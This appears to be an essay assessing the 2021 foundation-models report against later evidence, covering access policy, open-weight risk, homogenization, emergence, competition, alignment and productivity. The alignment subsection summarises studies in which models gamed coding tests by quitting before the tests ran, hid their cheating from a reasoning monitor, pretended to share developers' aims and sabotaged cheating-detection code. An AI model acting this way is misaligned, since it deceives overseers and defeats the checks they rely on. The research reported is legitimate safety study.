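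They suggested a review board to handle the approved applicants. A developer would announce which models were available, and a researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal covering the purpose, the access required and any ethical risks. At least three board members, including the developer, would review the proposal and make a recommendation. The developer would make the final decision, and the public could see whether it had gone against the board.

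Leaving the final decision to the developer gave up much of what the 2021 report had proposed. The report called for a neutral party to choose who got early access, because people would not trust the developer to do so. The change made it easier for companies to join, but the only penalty for ignoring the board would have been embarrassment. The board appears never to have been set up.

### Marginal risk

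The debate then turned to open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Bommasani and Liang co-wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. It proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what existing technology makes possible. An analyst first specifies the threat, then assesses how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work against it. The analyst then examines the evidence that open models make the threat worse and how easily people could defend against the added risk. The analyst also has to state any assumptions and uncertainties.

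Phishing shows why the comparison is useful. A model can write a convincing fake email, but so can a person, and email filters can block a message based on its sender or links, whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had put the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had brought large benefits, but argued that some models in the near future might be too dangerous to release openly. Outsiders can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. They recommended seeking those benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access.

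The two sides disagree mainly about what to do while evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added harm before governments restricted open models. That is sensible if mistakes can be reversed, but Seger and colleagues were worried about an irreversible mistake. Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last one released, every model can pass a marginal risk test while the total danger keeps growing.

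### Access before release in 2026

The US government has since taken on part of the role that the Stanford researchers wanted for a board. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The agencies also had to decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models" and design a voluntary framework for them.

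Under the order, a developer gives the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The partners get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

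Events that month made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access did not return until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a few organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. The group Protect Democracy had already sued for information about it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

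This resembles the 2021 proposal in some ways. Someone other than the developer examines a model before its wider release and has a say in who gets it first, and the report named federal auditors as an alternative to a board. But the report proposed that many kinds of people look for many kinds of fault, including bias, and be free to publish unflattering results, whereas the federal tests are classified and concentrate on cyber abilities.

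Government control also doesn't remove the suspicion of favouritism that the board was meant to prevent. If officials choose the first customers under unpublished rules, companies can suspect them of rewarding friends, just as critics might have suspected a developer. There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers. But that doesn't seem to justify secrecy about which models the framework covers or how officials choose who gets access.

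## The report's forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Besides misuse, the 2021 report made forecasts about homogenization, emergence, competition between developers, alignment and productivity. Few included dates or numbers, so whether they held up often depends on how one reads the wording. Some of the report's authors have since studied its claims about homogenization, emergence and productivity. For competition and alignment, this section makes its own comparison with later events.

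### Homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues warned that building many systems on one model could cause "consistent and arbitrary rejection, mis-classification, or ill-treatment" of the same individuals. To test this, researchers need to separate a shared flaw from bad luck, since a few people will fail everywhere even if the systems have nothing in common. *Picking on the Same Person* introduced a ratio for the purpose:

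share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

Suppose three employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of applicants. If the mistakes are independent, all three wrongly reject the same applicant 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 10 in 10,000. If the three programs are identical, they all wrongly reject the same 10%, or 1,000 in 10,000. The ratio of shared rejections to the number expected from independent mistakes is 1 in the first case and 100 in the second, although each employer's error rate is the same in both.

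The ratio measures how concentrated the failures are, so it can be very high even when few people are affected. Three identical programs that all fail the same 1% of people have a ratio of 10,000.

The 2022 experiments supported the forecast for shared data. The researchers trained models on German loan records and on US census data. They trained the models for different tasks on the same people's records in some runs, and on separate samples from the same pool in others. Models with shared records were generally more likely to fail the same people, although they were no less accurate.

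Experiments on sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. The researchers trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected the models adapted from CLIP to have the most failures in common, but models trained from scratch on the photographs had more. The researchers suspected that CLIP's much broader training had kept the adapted models from picking up quirks of that one collection. With a language model, the amount of homogenization depended on the method of adaptation, but the number of shared parameters did not predict it well. A method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as full fine-tuning, which changes all of them.

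Several of the same researchers later obtained records of real hiring decisions. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, and pymetrics trained models to compare their play with that of at least 50 employees in the role.

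Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. It rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if its decisions were independent, it would have rejected about 3% of these people every time. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the excess remained when the researchers used a baseline that accounted for this. Even among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got ten rejections. Kline, Rose and Walters had earlier sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies that did not share one supplier. A reanalysis of their data found no such excess.

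Applying more widely would have helped, since when pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, each applicant passed at least 52. But in a simulation of a somewhat broader job search, people needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the repeated rejections may have been deserved. The results support the report's warning about many employers relying on one supplier, but the models tested were small classifiers that worked on game scores, not foundation models.

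#### Errors that different companies' models share

Choosing a different company's model may not fully avoid the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

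Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. This matters for the report's worst case, in which the same flaw affects both a system and the failsafe meant to catch its errors. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that the grader tends to mark a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

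They also had 20 language models rate real CVs, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When language models ranked the applicants, about 20% got none, even if employers used different models. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions the baseline in such studies. Suppose two models take a test on which both always get the easy half right, and each independently has a 50% chance on every hard question. Each model is wrong 25% of the time, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 6.25% of questions. On average, both will be wrong on 12.5%, although neither has influenced the other and they share no flaw. The 2022 ratio of observed to expected joint failures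 would be 2.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make the affected questions look hard. They demonstrated this with 40 models of one type, which seemed unrelated until the researchers added other types for comparison. For the language models, they could not tell whether the agreement came from question difficulty or shared blind spots.

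This dispute makes little immediate difference to a person whom every system rejects, but it affects the remedy. Switching suppliers helps when the flaw is in one company's model, but not when the case is hard for all models.

Others doubt that shared algorithms do as much harm in a job market as the rejection figures suggest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that rejection by one employer need not mean rejection by all, even if they use the same ranking, because each candidate hired leaves the pool before the next employer chooses. As many people may find work as when employers use different algorithms, though not necessarily the same people. In simulations by Kim and colleagues where each employer had one vacancy, applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favourites had several offers to choose from. The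 employers did worse, since they were more likely to miss the best candidates. The argument is weaker when employers use a fixed pass mark, as pymetrics did, because a rejected applicant still fails after the favourites have been hired.

#### Similar ideas

The 2021 ethics section also predicted that foundation models could become an "epistemically and culturally homogenizing force". In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using numerical representations of their meaning. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly described it as a river or a weaver.

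These percentages are hard to interpret because answers to the same request will resemble each other anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) offers a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8 similarity, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect may be real, but the reanalysis left that question open. It also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

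Models' factual judgements converge too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

The report was right to expect many systems to make the same mistakes about the same people. It mostly emphasized a shared model as the cause, but a shared model has proved neither sufficient nor necessary for this to happen. The ethics section's secondary suggestion, that separate models trained on similar data would make similar errors, now looks at least as important.

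### Emergence

In the safety section, Bommasani and colleagues predicted that abilities would "grow and change in unexpected ways as models scale". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which Bommasani and Liang wrote with Jason Wei of Google and others, collected examples. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One example was GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add three-digit numbers, but performance rose sharply from that size up.

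Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, also at Stanford, argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. Most of the examples they examined used scores that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for correct digits, its arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. They also scored ordinary image models more harshly, which made the models appear to gain abilities suddenly.

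A task with ten steps illustrates the effect. Suppose a model gets credit only if every step is right, and its mistakes are independent:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each step of a task can climb steadily while its score for the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A researcher who records only the score for the whole task will see what looks like a new ability.

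Later work suggests that the choice of metric does not fully explain these jumps in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother metrics. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that some jumps can be predicted by fine-tuning small models on a task and using the results to estimate when larger models would manage it from a prompt alone. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation.

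The criticism applies to only one of the report's two meanings of emergence, the appearance of new abilities with scale. It doesn't affect the broader meaning, since learned behaviour is equally hard to inspect whether it improves smoothly or suddenly.

Even for the narrower meaning, a good metric helps only if researchers think to test the relevant ability. Partial credit could have shown that GPT-3's predecessors were getting better at addition, but researchers would first have had to wonder whether a text predictor could add. Users may also have good reason to care about all-or-nothing scores, since an AI travel agent that gets nine of ten steps right can still book the wrong flight. The forecast that scale would bring surprises has held up, but some of the surprises were avoidable.

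### Who controls the technology

The report's introduction described OpenAI and Anthropic as startups that could still afford to train the largest models. It predicted that as costs rose, "even startups, despite their agility, will find it difficult to compete" with the largest technology companies. The prediction was wrong about those two companies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT months before Google opened its rival, Bard, to the public. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers.

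The reasoning behind the forecast was better than the forecast. The report cited an estimate that GPT-3 had cost at least $4.6 million to train. The estimate for GPT-4 is $78 million, about 17 times as much. OpenAI and Anthropic covered such costs largely with money and computing from the companies that the report had expected to beat them. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

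The barrier to entry rose, as the report expected. Two startups overcame it with help, but companies that can attract sums like these are no longer evidence that small companies can compete.

#### Open models

The report also expected the gap between private models and those open to the community to "remain large if not grow". The first openly downloadable model of GPT-3's size, BLOOM, appeared in July 2022, about two years after GPT-3. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind.

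Measured in time, the gap has narrowed. But a few months can still matter a lot when models improve quickly, and the laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. The report was more accurate about who would be able to train these models. It mentioned volunteer efforts such as EleutherAI as a possible counterweight, but the leading open-weight models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Universities can download and study these models, which they couldn't do with GPT-3, but few could afford to train an equivalent.

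Downloading a model also reveals little about how its maker produced it. In 2023, the Stanford center began publishing the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about things such as training data, labour, computing and the use of their models. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, when companies supplied information directly to the researchers. It fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That year, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

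The fall probably overstates how much companies changed, because the 2025 edition used different criteria and covered some companies for the first time. Still, an average of 40 is low for products that so many others build on. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, described progress as uneven and warned that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The 2021 report criticised companies for reversing a trend towards open science, and this has remained true of the leading closed models.

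### Alignment

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* said in its safety section that "goal-directed behavior may emerge despite not being explicitly optimized for". It argued that a model trained to predict the next word of persuasive writing may have to learn how people argue for what they want, and that the right prompt could then bring out that behaviour. It also discussed reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. In one example it cited, a program for landing aircraft got a perfect score by applying enormous forces that exploited a flaw in the simulator.

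The report predicted further trouble if developers used rewards to train models across many tasks. Its narrower warning about deception was that models might learn it from human data, or from training alongside many other agents in a simulated world where deceiving others was an advantage.

Developers have since made training by reward a standard part of building these models. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described one effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They rewarded a model for writing programs that passed a set of tests. It found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as making the program quit before the tests ran. The model often wrote these plans in its reasoning, where a second model could spot them. When the researchers penalised it for stating the plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning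 them.

This is good evidence for the general forecast, because OpenAI wanted working programs but the rewards also trained the model to fool the tests. It's weaker evidence about deception, since the model hid its plans only after the researchers penalised it for stating them.

Learning to cheat can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where those tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable largely prevented these other behaviors, even though it still used the tricks.

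Anthropic had introduced the model to the tricks in advance, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training. The safety section was right that unwanted strategies would appear and that developers would need ways to detect them. This evidence largely doesn't test the section's specific scenario, in which agents learn deception from one another in a simulated world.

### Productivity

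The economics section called foundation models "likely to substantially increase both productivity and innovation". Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the section, later studied 5,179 customer support agents with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. *Generative AI at Work* (2023) reported that access to an AI assistant raised the number of problems the agents resolved per hour by 14% on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced. Wider effects are harder to find. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, though neither directly measures productivity. The section had allowed for a delay, noting that general-purpose technologies such as electricity can take decades to change how people work and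 that official statistics miss some of the benefits. Its forecast has held for some jobs, but five years is too short to judge it for whole economies.
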